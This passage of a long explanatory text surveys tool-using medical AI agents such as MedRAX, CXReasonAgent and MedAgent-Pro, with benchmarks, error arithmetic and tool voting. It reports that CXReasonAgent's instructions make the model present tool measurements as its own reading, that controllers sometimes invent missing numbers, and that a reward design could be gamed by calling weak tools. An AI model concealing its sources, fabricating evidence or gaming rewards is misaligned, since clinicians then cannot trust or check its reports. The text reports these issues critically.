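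X is the case (the images and the question), and P is the instructions, including the tool descriptions. At step l, the controller f writes reasoning C_l and picks a set of tools T_l, whose results are E_l. The subscript "<l" means "from all earlier steps", so a wrong result stays in the input for the rest of the case unless the software removes it. The loop ends when the controller picks no tools or, in the team's experiments, after seven steps.

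It is less clear how much the written reasoning helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested ReAct on tasks including AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and found that the gains came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, not from alternating reasoning with actions. The finding may not apply to newer models trained specifically to use tools, but it is a reason to test a medical agent on cases unlike the examples in its instructions.

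### What one call looks like

Function calling is the feature that lets a model produce such requests reliably. The developer gives the model each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. A request to measure the heart could look like this:

```json
{"name": "measure_heart",
 "arguments": {"image_path": "film_12.png"}}
```

The tool might return:

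```json
{"heart_width": 250, "lung_width": 500, "ratio": 0.50,
 "threshold": {"PA": 0.50, "AP": 0.55}}
```

The tool and file names are invented, but the numbers come from a sample result that Lee and colleagues give for CXReasonAgent. Widths are in pixels. The choice between the two cut-offs depends on the view, which the sample does not include, so a controller with only this result would need another call to get it.

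Function calling covers the exchange between the model and the application that uses it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the exchange between that application and the server that runs the tool. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024. A hospital that puts its segmentation program behind an MCP server can use it with any agent that supports the protocol, without writing a new connection for each one.

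Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how an application gets a list of tools from a server and passes their names, descriptions and schemas to the model. When the model selects a tool, the application sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. The list can depend on the user's permissions, so a server could offer record-editing tools only to staff who are allowed to edit records.

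A tool can also have an output schema, which lets the application check the format of a result. This check would catch a heart width that arrives as a word instead of a number, but not a measurement of the wrong structure.

The protocol separates two kinds of error. Protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, are hard for a model to fix. Tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format or a value out of range, should go back to the model so it can correct the call and try again. A tool that outlines the wrong organ causes neither kind of error, because it reports the result as a success.

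The July 2026 version also dropped sessions, so each request is now self-contained, according to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). If a server has to keep something between calls, such as a loaded CT scan, it can return an identifier that the model repeats in later calls. An agent comparing two scans could therefore repeat the wrong identifier and send a valid request about the wrong scan.

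### What clinical tools return

A designer can sort tools by what they return, because this largely determines what the controller can check.

| Result | Example | What the controller can check | What it can't tell from the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Probabilities for 18 chest findings | Whether the label fits the other evidence | Whether findings scored at 95% are present 95% of the time at this hospital |
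| Outline | Mask of the right lung | Rough position and shape, if it can see the mask on the film | Whether the edge is exact |
| Measurement | Cardiothoracic ratio | Arithmetic, units and plausible range | Whether the tool measured the right structure |
| Retrieved text | Passage from a guideline | The date, and whether the passage supports the answer | Whether the search missed a newer or more relevant passage |
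| Calculation | Kidney function from a blood test | The formula and the inputs used | Whether the inputs are correct for this patient |
| Change to a record | New drug order | Whether the record now contains the order | Whether the order is right for the patient |

Some tools return free text. MedRAX can call CheXagent and LLaVA-Med, two medical vision-language models that answer questions about an image, and another model that writes whole reports. Free text is harder to check than a label because one paragraph can mix several findings, often without a probability for any of them. MedRAX also has a tool that generates synthetic chest X-rays, which can illustrate a finding but provide no evidence about the patient.

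Calculators are the easiest tools to verify, but they still give wrong results when their inputs are wrong. Laboratories report creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in either milligrams per decilitre or micromoles per litre, and 1 mg/dL is about 88 µmol/L. If the controller sends 88 to a calculator that expects mg/dL, the formula will run correctly and give an absurd result. A calculator that rejects values outside a plausible range would instead return an error that the controller can fix.

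Changes to a record need the strictest controls because other people act on them. Deleting a wrong order doesn't help if a nurse has already given the drug. Fan and colleagues describe agents that connect to hospital record systems and use FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. After writing an order, an agent can read the record to confirm that the system saved the order. The Model Context Protocol documentation recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations.

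### MMedAgent, MedRAX and CXReasonAgent

Li, Yan and colleagues presented MMedAgent in 2024 as an agent for several kinds of medical images. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Med on examples that each contained a request, the matching tool calls and an answer that used the results. The examples covered six tools, for tasks such as classification, segmentation and report writing. This training builds tool selection into the model's weights, which helps a small model that would otherwise choose tools badly. Fallahpour and colleagues object that adding a tool then requires retraining.

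MMedAgent outperformed GPT-4o in its developers' tests, but that comparison is now largely outdated. On the chest X-ray questions described below, GPT-4o scores 56.4% without tools and the newer GPT-5.5 scores 82.4%.

MedRAX needs no training. Its standard version uses GPT-4o as the controller. A developer adds a tool by writing a short piece of code that defines the tool's inputs, outputs and abilities. To test MedRAX, Fallahpour and colleagues built ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 six-choice questions from 675 published cases. Other researchers have since built more benchmarks for clinical tool agents, including *MedCTA* (2026).

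MedRAX scored 63.1% on ChestAgentBench, 6.7 percentage points above GPT-4o alone. CheXagent scored 39.5% and LLaVA-Med 28.7%, while guessing would give about 17%. GPT-4o generated the questions from the text of each case, so they may favor the way GPT-4o describes findings. This would affect its scores with and without tools, so it is a bigger problem for comparisons with other models.

Results on an older benchmark, CheXbench, were mixed. Tools raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.9% to 68.7% on one set of image questions but lowered it from 85.4% to 82.9% on another. On a task that required telling similar findings apart, MedRAX scored 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. CheXagent, one of the tools available to MedRAX, scored 59.0% on its own.

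Li, Jia and colleagues later ran MedRAX with newer controllers on ChestAgentBench. The GPT-4o row repeats the original result.

| Controller | Alone | With MedRAX's tools | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.4% | 63.1% | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 63.1% | 64.0% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.4% | 83.1% | 0.7 |

With GPT-5.5 as the controller, the tools produced a net gain of about 18 correct answers in 2,500. The toolset had hardly changed while the controllers had improved greatly, so the tools had less to add. How the controller uses the tools still matters, since a memory of past tool calls raised GPT-5.5's score to 85.7%.

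CXReasonAgent is narrower, handling 12 tasks on chest X-rays that cover the heart, the aorta and nearby structures, the airways and the quality of the film. For each question, the language model runs once to identify the task, once to decide whether the user wants a measurement or a marked-up image, and once to write the answer from the tool's output. The tools apply fixed geometric rules, so the same film always gives the same result. To judge whether the patient breathed in deeply enough, for example, the tool counts the ribs visible above the diaphragm and requires at least nine.

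Because each answer can include both the measurement and the clinical criterion, a doctor can disagree with either one separately. However, under its instructions, the language model must write as if it had examined the film itself and must not mention that the information came from elsewhere. A doctor who reads only the reply could mistake a tool's measurement for the model's own reading of the image. Another developer could easily change these instructions.

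Lee and colleagues checked Gemini 3 Flash's grades by having GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, grade 100 of the agent's conversations from a test with adaptive questions. When Gemini 3 Flash was also the controller, the two judges gave almost identical scores for faithfulness to the tools' evidence, 99.7% and 99.8%. When the smaller Qwen3-8B was the controller, Gemini 3 Flash gave 97.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 91.7%, so the choice of judge mattered more for the weaker controller.

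The team also tried replacing the language model with fixed templates, inserting the correct tool output for every question into standard sentences. All the replies were faithful to the evidence, but only 74 of 100 conversations had a complete and faithful answer to every question. The templates failed on requests such as "is the aorta enlarged, and can you show me?", where they returned the picture without the conclusion. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent answered every question completely and faithfully in 90.5% of conversations on the full set, even though it had to select the evidence itself.

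When CXReasonAgent selects the wrong evidence, the controller may make up the missing evidence. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash requested a marked-up image when the user had asked for a measurement, then made up numbers and units. In another, Qwen3-8B wrote that it had received evidence about the heart instead of the mediastinum, the space between the lungs, but still answered with unsupported thresholds. A program could prevent the second error by withholding any result whose task doesn't match the question.

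### Choices at each step

Agents differ in whether they follow a fixed order of steps. CXReasonAgent always follows the same three stages, although the model chooses the evidence. In MedRAX, the controller chooses the next step after every result. A fixed order is easier to test and suits questions that always need the same measurements. A free order suits cases where one finding determines the next examination, but it needs a limit on time or steps. *MedAgent-Pro* (2025) falls between the two, planning the diagnosis from guidelines before it analyses the patient's data.

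The controller also has to decide whether to call a tool at all. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MEISSA*, trained a model with 4 billion weights to make this choice. They first gave it questions without tools and kept its correct answers as training examples. A stronger model, also without tools, then tried the questions the first model had missed. Agents tried only the questions that both models failed, and their successful trajectories became examples of when and how to act. The finished model could take up to 4 steps with ordinary tools, 6 with tools that return images, and 12 in debates or simulated consultations.

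**One call or several.** A controller can run tools in parallel if none needs another's result. In the pleural effusion example, a classifier and a report writer could run together, but the grounding tool needs the name of the disease first. If three independent tools take 2, 3 and 10 seconds, they take 15 seconds one after another and 10 seconds together, provided the hardware can handle all three. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) recommends consulting more than one medical tool before moving on, because each is imperfect. This requires more computation and creates more disagreements to resolve.

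**Text or new images.** A segmentation tool can return the lung's area as a number or the film with the outline drawn on it. Text is shorter and works with any language model. An image lets a controller that can process images detect errors, such as an outline that includes part of the stomach. Some of the agents that Chen and colleagues used for training could zoom in on a region, receive the enlarged crop as a new image, and choose the next action based on it. CXReasonAgent's controller can't make such checks because it never receives the film. CXReasonAgent can return a marked-up image to the user, so the doctor has to do the checking.

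Each extra tool can fill a gap, but it also lengthens the controller's instructions and gives it another chance to choose the wrong tool. Choosing is hardest when the tools' descriptions overlap. Li, Jia and colleagues show a case in which an agent sent a question to LLaVA-Med and got the diagnosis wrong, while using CheXagent led to the right one. Both tools can answer questions about chest X-rays, and the controller can't tell from their descriptions which is more reliable for a particular case.

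More tools can also mean many more calls. With Qwen3-VL 32B as the controller, the MedRAX setup averaged almost eight calls per case to just three of its six tools (grounding, classification and report writing). Some cases include several films, which may partly explain this number. Fallahpour and colleagues noticed in early trials that neither relying completely on tools nor avoiding them worked best, though they did not test this formally.

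### How errors compound

Suppose an agent has to outline the heart, measure it and interpret the result, and each step succeeds 90% of the time when the previous ones are correct. The probability that all three succeed is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

If steps fail independently and each succeeds 90% of the time, all ten steps in a sequence would succeed about 35% of the time. For three steps to all succeed 90% of the time, each would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time.

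The same effect appears in long conversations, even when the questions don't all depend on one another. With Gemini 3 Flash, CXReasonAgent handled an average of 96.8% of the turns in a conversation correctly, counting both its choice of evidence and its reply. Conversations averaged about 11 turns, so if errors were independent, about 70% of conversations would have none (0.968¹¹ ≈ 0.70). The measured share of error-free conversations was 73.4%.

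The 73% in the three-step example is the chance that every step is right, which can differ from the chance that the final answer is right. Small measurement errors matter most near a cut-off. If the true cardiothoracic ratio is 0.42 and a poor outline gives 0.45, the answer is still "normal". If the true ratio is 0.49, an error of the same size on a PA film changes the answer to "enlarged".

A later step can catch an earlier error only if it has information that didn't come from the earlier step. For example, if the widths of the heart and chest both come from a bad outline, dividing one by the other won't reveal the error unless the result is impossible, such as a heart wider than the chest. Checking the outline against the film can reveal it, as can using a second tool that measures the heart in another way.

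Suppose a check catches 80% of the errors at each step, raises no false alarms, and leads to a second attempt that succeeds 90% of the time. Each step then succeeds with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.972, and all three succeed about 92% of the time. The second attempt has to differ from the first, because a tool that follows fixed rules will return the same bad outline every time it receives the same film.

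MedRAX caught one such error when identifying a tube on an X-ray. LLaVA-Med gave the wrong answer, but the controller combined the other tools' results and correctly identified a chest tube. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they were trained on the same data. MedRAX's classifier and grounding tool were both trained on the MIMIC-CXR and PadChest X-ray collections, so they may make the same mistakes.

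Starting again from the film for each question can also stop an error from spreading. Lee and colleagues replaced each model's earlier replies with correct ones before asking the next question. This raised the share of faithful replies from 43.1% to 81.1% for Gemini 3 Flash reading films directly. Some of this gain probably came from the model copying measurements from the corrected replies. CXReasonAgent, using the same language model, stayed at 99.7% because it took its evidence for each question from the tools instead of its earlier replies.

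## Planning a diagnosis from guidelines and measurements

A controller that chooses each step as it goes can overlook a measurement that the diagnosis depends on. MedAgent-Pro, a system from the National University of Singapore and the University of Oxford, first looks up the disease and plans which signs to check and which tools can check them. It then follows that plan for every patient who might have the disease. The paper appeared in 2025, and ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted a revised version for 2026.

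The controller is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. It writes the plan, selects the steps for each patient, evaluates intermediate results and sets the weights for the final decision. The team did not fine-tune it for these tasks.

Glaucoma is the main test case. The optic nerve leaves the eye at the optic disc, which has a paler hollow in the middle called the cup. Glaucoma destroys nerve fibres, so the rim of tissue around the cup thins and the cup takes up more of the disc. Doctors can see this on a fundus photograph, a picture of the back of the eye, and measure it with the vertical cup-to-disc ratio, the cup's height divided by the disc's.

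### Writing a plan for a disease

The ICLR version of *MedAgent-Pro* describes a library of more than 4,000 articles on over 1,000 diseases from MedlinePlus, a health website of the US National Library of Medicine. The software first narrows the library using short summaries that list the organs and diseases each article covers. It then cuts the remaining articles into chunks of 300 tokens and retrieves the five most relevant. GPT-4o therefore plans from at most 1,500 tokens of retrieved text, or about two pages.

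MedlinePlus is a consumer health service. The model can learn from its pages which tests doctors use for glaucoma, but a specialist society's guideline would be a better source for exact cut-offs.

GPT-4o summarizes the retrieved text as a guideline:

G = V(R(K))

K is the library, R is the retrieval step and V is GPT-4o. From the guideline G, the model draws up a list I of indicators, such as the cup-to-disc ratio. It then writes a plan in which each step has the form:

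r_i = a_i(o_i)

Here o_i is the input, a_i is the action and r_i is the result. Each action is a fixed Python function tied to a tool, and the plan records what kind of data each step takes and returns. This makes some planning mistakes easy to detect. For example, a program can reject a plan that sends a photograph to the step that calculates the ratio, because that step takes outlines.

When only a fundus photograph is available, the glaucoma plan in an earlier version of *MedAgent-Pro* comes down to these steps:

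| Input | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | Look for bleeding at the disc | Yes, no or uncertain |
| Whole photograph | Outline the cup and the disc | Two outlines |
| Two outlines | Divide the cup's height by the disc's | Cup-to-disc ratio |
| Two outlines | Measure the rim in several directions | Rim thickness |
| Area around the disc | Look for wasting of the surrounding tissue | Yes, no or uncertain |

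The plan depends on the disease, not the patient, so an eye specialist could read and correct it once, before anyone uses it. But someone has to name the suspected disease first, and a plan for glaucoma won't find a detached retina.

### Following the plan for one patient

For each patient, GPT-4o keeps only the steps whose inputs are available:

M = {P_i ∈ P | o_i ∈ D}

P is the full plan, D is the patient's data and M is the set of steps that remain. If the patient has a fundus photograph but no OCT scan (a cross-section of the retina made with light), M excludes the steps that need the scan.

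GPT-4o makes visual judgements itself, such as whether the tissue around the disc has wasted, and uses tools for measurements. The earlier version uses a segmentation tool to outline the cup and disc. A short program then calculates the cup-to-disc ratio from the outlines. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2023) built the segmentation tool in *Medical SAM Adapter* by adding small layers to Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and training only those layers, which have 13 million weights, or 2% of the total.

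After each step, GPT-4o gives the result one of three labels:

- **Complete:** the result is one of the indicators on the list.
- **Continue:** the result is an intermediate one, such as an outline, and looks reliable, so it goes on to the next step.
- **Terminate:** the result looks unreliable, so this line of analysis stops and its indicator does not count.

GPT-4o judges whether a result is reliable by checking the quality of the input and whether the result is plausible. This step, which the team calls reflection, can prevent a bad outline from being used to calculate the ratio, but only if GPT-4o detects the problem.

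The system then adds up the completed indicators:

ρ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_l r_l

Each r is 1 if the indicator is abnormal, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 if it is normal. GPT-4o chooses the weights w based on how much each indicator matters in its reading of the guideline. If the risk score ρ reaches a threshold θ, the diagnosis is positive. Because the weights are not fitted to patient outcomes, a score of 0.65 does not mean a 65% chance of disease.

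### A glaucoma case with invented measurements

Suppose a tool outlines a cup 84 pixels high in a disc 120 pixels high. The ratio is 84/120 = 0.70, which is above the cut-off of 0.6 that the earlier version uses in an example, so the first indicator is 1. The rim thickness is uncertain (0.5), and the tissue around the disc looks normal (0). The measurements are invented, but the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the threshold of 0.4 come from an example in the ICLR version. The risk score is:

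0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

The diagnosis is glaucoma. If the tool drew the cup 13 pixels (about 15%) too short, the ratio would become 71/120 = 0.59 and the first indicator would change to 0. The risk score would then fall to 0.15, reversing the diagnosis.

The reliability check could easily miss this, because 0.59 is a perfectly ordinary ratio. Even if GPT-4o did reject the outline, the outcome would depend on how the system treats the missing indicator:

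| How the system treats the ratio | Risk score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outline, abnormal (1) | 0.65 | Glaucoma |
| Unreliable outline, uncertain (0.5) | 0.40 | Glaucoma, exactly at the threshold |
| Unreliable outline, ratio left out and the other weights raised to 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.30 | Healthy |
| Bad outline accepted, normal (0) | 0.15 | Healthy |

Leaving out a bad measurement is better than trusting it, but here the patient with glaucoma would still get a negative result. The system could avoid this by withholding a diagnosis whenever its most important indicator is missing.

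The cut-off makes the problem worse because a ratio of 0.61 counts as much as one of 0.90, while one of 0.59 does not count at all. If the first indicator rose gradually with the ratio, a small error in the outline would change the risk score only slightly.

### Results on eyes, hearts and published cases

The team tested the system on three sets of cases. REFUGE2 contains fundus photographs with expert outlines of the cup and disc and a label for glaucoma. MITEA has 536 three-dimensional ultrasound scans of the heart from 143 people. The third set comes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a public quiz.

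The ICLR version compares MedAgent-Pro with GPT-4o alone and with other agent systems that also use GPT-4o. These include MMedAgent, the tool-calling agent for several kinds of images, and MDAgents, in which language models discuss a case.

| System (scores in %) | Journal cases, accuracy | Glaucoma, balanced accuracy | Heart disease, balanced accuracy | Glaucoma, F1 | Heart disease, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
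| MedAgent-Pro | 81.7 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| MDAgents | 73.8 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 22.2 | 30.3 |
| MMedAgent | 71.7 | 52.4 | 55.0 | 16.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o alone | 70.9 | 56.4 | 56.8 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| LLaVA-Med | 26.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med classified nearly every patient as healthy, so its F1 score was 0. Discussion between models adds no new measurements, and for glaucoma it hardly improved on GPT-4o alone.

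The main heart measurement is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. If the ventricle holds 200 ml when full and 148 ml after the beat, the ejection fraction is (200 − 148)/200 = 26%, which is very low. MedAgent-Pro outlines the ventricle and calculates this figure. In the earlier version, the general-purpose models could not process three-dimensional scans, so the team gave them three random slices and averaged the results over ten tries. The heart comparison therefore partly measures the advantage of having the whole scan. MITEA has several scans per person, so its 536 scans provide less independent evidence than scans from 536 different people would.

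The advantage was smaller on the journal cases, which include everyday photographs that the system had no suitable tool to measure. The system still scored 10.8 percentage points above GPT-4o alone, so the workflow seems to help even without measurements. The quiz and its answers are public, so GPT-4o may have seen some of the cases in training, which would raise its scores both with and without the workflow.

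The team also ran the system on 12 chest X-ray tasks from MIMIC, a large collection of hospital data, and asked doctors to rank the tasks by difficulty. The system took more steps on the tasks the doctors ranked harder. This suggests its plans match the complexity of the problem, but a long plan can still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

All these results depend on a controller from 2024. A newer controller might narrow the gap, as one did for MedRAX, but it would still need a way to measure the cup.

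### What the plan, the tools and the checks contribute

The team added the parts one at a time to separate their effects. Adding a plan raised balanced accuracy by 19.5 percentage points and F1 by 15.4. Adding measurement tools to the plan raised balanced accuracy by 12.6 points and F1 by 34.5. In another test, the team gave GPT-4o the same tools without the plan or the rest of the workflow.

The reason becomes clearer when the scores are converted into patients. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 test photographs show glaucoma. If a system finds a share *a* of the glaucoma cases and correctly clears a share *b* of the healthy eyes, then:

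balanced accuracy = (a + b)/2

F1 = 0.2a / (0.1 + 0.1a + 0.9(1 − b))

Each pair of scores gives two equations, which have one solution for *a* and *b*. The last two columns are estimates calculated this way, and they would change if glaucoma were more or less common in the test set.

| Setup | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Glaucoma cases found, of 100 | Healthy eyes wrongly flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
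| GPT-4o alone | 56.4% | 21.1% | about 30 | about 150 |
| Tools, no plan | 74.4% | 52.3% | 55 | 55 |
| Plan, no measurement tools | 75.9% | 36.5% | 81 | 263 |
| Plan and tools | 88.5% | 71.0% | 83 | 50 |
| Plan, tools and step checking | 90.4% | 76.4% | 85 | 37 |

With a plan but no measurements, GPT-4o checks for the right signs and finds most of the glaucoma, but it also reports those signs in more than a quarter of healthy eyes. It raises few false alarms when it has tools but no plan, but it misses almost half of the glaucoma. In that setup it had a segmentation model and a coding tool, but it failed to write the code to calculate a ratio from two outlines. Most of the full system's improvement comes from combining the plan and the tools.

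Step checking added 1.9 percentage points of balanced accuracy for glaucoma and 4.4 for heart disease. Its value for glaucoma is uncertain, because the earlier version of *MedAgent-Pro* describes no such check but reports the same final balanced accuracy (90.4%) and F1 (76.4%). For heart disease, balanced accuracy rose from 66.8% to 77.8% between versions, and F1 rose from 52.6% to 72.3%. GPT-4o's results also changed between versions, and in the earlier tests it refused to give a clear diagnosis in most cases.

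The earlier version also compared the weighted sum, whose weights GPT-4o had chosen, with letting GPT-4o make the final decision. When GPT-4o made the diagnosis from all four glaucoma indicators, balanced accuracy was 75.9% and F1 was 44.8%, far below the results of the weighted sum. The team found that GPT-4o tended to concentrate on some indicators and ignore others, and that it was less likely to diagnose glaucoma if even one looked normal. Without the cup-to-disc ratio, its diagnoses became so conservative that F1 fell to 14.3% on two indicators, compared with 70.4% for the weighted sum on the same two.

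More indicators did not always help:

| Glaucoma indicators | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cup-to-disc ratio only | 81.7% | 65.9% |
| Tissue wasting only | 81.0% | 74.6% |
| Rim thickness only | 70.8% | 31.3% |
| Bleeding only | 66.8% | 29.6% |
| Ratio and tissue wasting | 93.8% | 78.7% |
| Ratio, tissue wasting and rim thickness | 90.1% | 81.5% |
| All four | 90.4% | 76.4% |

Using two of the indicators gave a higher balanced accuracy than using all four. Bleeding was the least reliable indicator, because the system had no dedicated tool for detecting it and the general tools raised many false alarms. A developer might drop the weak indicators after seeing such results, but would then need to test the smaller set on new photographs, since the best of several combinations on one test set is likely to look better than it is.

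### Bad outlines and good explanations

The team also deliberately added errors to the outlines and found that the accuracy of the measurements directly affected the diagnosis, for the reason shown in the worked case above. The cup outline is probably less accurate than the disc outline. Three earlier segmentation networks that Wu and colleagues tested scored 93 to 94 for the disc but only 80 to 85 for the cup, on a scale where 100 means perfect overlap with the expert's outline.

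Clinicians also rated the system, and the ICLR abstract of *MedAgent-Pro* presents their evaluation as support for the system's clinical relevance. Such ratings help show whether a doctor can follow the reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that the reasoning is correct, as two sample answers in the earlier version illustrate.

In the first, the system diagnoses glaucoma partly because the rim is much thinner on the side nearest the temple, which it says breaks the "ISNT rule". Under that rule, a healthy rim is thickest at the bottom, followed by the top, the side nearest the nose, and the temple side, so a thin edge there is consistent with a healthy eye. The system also cites a cup-to-disc ratio of 0.681, which is a better reason for concern.

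The other answer describes a man with an ejection fraction of 26% and a left ventricle 62 mm across (the normal maximum is 58 mm). It gives hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease in which the heart muscle thickens, as the probable diagnosis, but a weak, enlarged ventricle is more typical of dilated cardiomyopathy. The experiment would count either diagnosis as correct, because the team reduced MITEA's seven categories to whether the person had heart disease. A clinician would need to know which disease the man had to choose a treatment.

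### Does it beat expert models?

According to the ICLR abstract, MedAgent-Pro also outperforms leading expert models. For glaucoma, the team compared it with two models built for eye images. MedAgent-Pro beat VisionUnite, which had a balanced accuracy of 85.8% and an F1 of 73.1%, by 4.6 and 3.3 percentage points. RetiZero scored only 50.8% and 18.4%. The lead over VisionUnite is much smaller than the lead over GPT-4o. The two approaches can also be combined. Using VisionUnite instead of GPT-4o for the visual judgements raised MedAgent-Pro's balanced accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%.

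The team describes its language model, GPT-4o, as zero-shot because it had no training on the task, but the whole system isn't zero-shot, since the team trained the segmentation tool to outline the cup and disc. This kind of training makes a large difference. On abdominal scans, with one click to mark each organ, Wu and colleagues' tool reached an average overlap of 88%, compared with 55% for the original Segment Anything model.

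The paper does not identify the photographs used to train the outlining tool, but they probably came from REFUGE, the collection used for the glaucoma test. The tool's guide on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, uses REFUGE as its training example. KidsWithTokens' *Medical Adapters Zoo* offers ready-made versions for the cup and the disc, and credits their training to Ziyue Wang, the first author of MedAgent-Pro, but it does not identify the training data either. If the tool was trained on REFUGE, it was trained on photographs from the same source as the test, while GPT-4o and LLaVA-Med had no such preparation. It is unknown whether the tool was also trained on the test photographs themselves, which would be a more serious problem.

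MedAgent-Pro had an area under the curve of 95.1%, against 88.3% for the winning team in the REFUGE2 challenge. The entrants also had training photographs from the challenge, so familiarity with the dataset would not by itself explain the gap. But the two systems may have been tested on different photographs. MedAgent-Pro's developers describe 1,200 images, all 2,124 × 2,056 pixels. According to the documentation of mednet, a software package for medical images, the original REFUGE collection of 2018 has 1,200 images, but only the training photographs are that size. The validation and test photographs are 1,634 × 1,634 pixels. Unless both systems were scored on the same images, the difference of 6.8 percentage points does not show which is better.

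The outlining tool also needs a click or a box to mark what it should outline. In training, Wu and colleagues' software could place these marks using the expert's outline. A clinic has no such outline for a new patient, so a person or another program has to mark the disc, and mistakes in marking it would affect the ratio.

Performance may also drop with a different camera. Perez, Gupta and Oruc (2026) note in *SAMURAI* that conventional networks for outlining the optic nerve often do worse on photographs taken with other devices or protocols. To find out whether MedAgent-Pro beats a specialist model, a hospital would have to run both on the same photographs from its own cameras, using patients whose images neither system was trained on.

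## Deciding which tool to believe

A tool can suit a task and still be wrong about a particular patient. A segmentation tool that usually outlines the optic cup well may draw it badly on a dim photograph, and it returns the cup-to-disc ratio in the same format either way. In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, the outlines and ratios from three segmentation tools for 400 eye photographs. For 178 of the photographs, the model's answer was right without the tools and wrong with them.

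An agent with several tools for the same job can compare their answers, but it then needs a way to choose when they disagree.

### When tools make the same mistakes

The simplest rule is a majority vote. Suppose three tools each answer a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of patients. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or about 90%

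If the tools are always wrong about the same patients, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single tool. Other patterns of error give results outside this range. In each row below, every tool is wrong about 20 of 100 patients.

| How the errors fall | Patients with a wrong majority | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same patient | 0 | 100% |
| Independently | about 10 | 90% |
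| All three on the same patients | 20 | 80% |
| Always exactly two on the same patient | 30 | 70% |

In the last row, the tools make 60 errors in total, two on each of 30 patients. A vote can therefore be wrong more often than any of the tools it combines, although the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that the vote's error rate is never more than twice the tools' average.

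Adding voters also helps less when errors overlap. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as:

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of voters, p is each voter's accuracy, and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' correctness. Dividing N by the second bracket gives the number of independent voters with the same variance. Six tools with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 6/2.5 = 2.4 independent ones, and adding more tools with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3.

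General language models often make the same mistakes. On one benchmark in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. This overlap was greater among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Imaging tools may share fewer errors if their developers trained them on different data, but a hospital would have to measure this on its own patients.

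### Learning when to overrule the majority

In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to combine tools case by case, using a method they call Collaborative Synergy Reinforcement Learning (CSRL).

It starts from the gap between the best single tool and an ideal policy. Suppose tool A is right for 80 of 100 patients, and tool B is right for 70, including 12 of the 20 that A gets wrong. Always using A gives 80%, while switching to B for exactly those 12 patients would give 92%. Gan and colleagues define the gap as:

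Δ = R_single − R_ideal

R_single is the average loss of the best single tool. R_ideal is the lowest average loss that any rule could achieve using the image, the question and the tools' outputs. The gap, R_single − R_ideal, is never negative, because always using the best single tool is one such rule.

The controller is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose vision-language model. It receives a chest X-ray and a question about one finding, such as fluid around the lung. It can call six tools: CheXagent, CheXzero, MedKLIP and three DenseNets that share a design but were trained on different X-ray collections. Each tool returns a score for the finding, and the controller answers with a probability.

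Training compares the rewards of 16 trajectories for each question. The main reward uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability p and the truth y (1 if the finding is present, 0 if it is absent):

Brier reward = 1 − (p − y)²

This reward favors calibrated probabilities. If the finding is present in 70% of the cases the controller cannot tell apart, answering 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while answering 1 earns 0.70. The reward is zero if the controller has no valid tool result or gives no readable probability.

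A second reward depends on the majority vote of the tools that the controller called. The controller earns 0.1 if it is right and the majority is wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong and the majority is right. It also earns 0.1 for using the required format. Suppose two tools report no fluid and a third reports fluid:

| Truth | Controller's probability of fluid | Brier reward | Override reward | Format reward | Total |
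|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.8 | 0.96 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 1.16 |
| Fluid | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| No fluid | 0.8 | 0.36 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| No fluid | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.06 |

The bonus and the penalty are equal, so overruling the majority increases the expected reward only if the controller is right more than half the time when it does so. Gan and colleagues prove that maximizing this reward also widens the lead over the best single tool. But the proof treats the vote's error rate as fixed, while in practice the controller chooses which tools vote, so it could get the bonus by calling weak tools and overruling them. The bonus is small next to the Brier reward, which limits this problem.

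Most training cases teach little about disagreement because the tools agree. The team therefore oversampled cases where they split, using the entropy of the share s of tools that were right:

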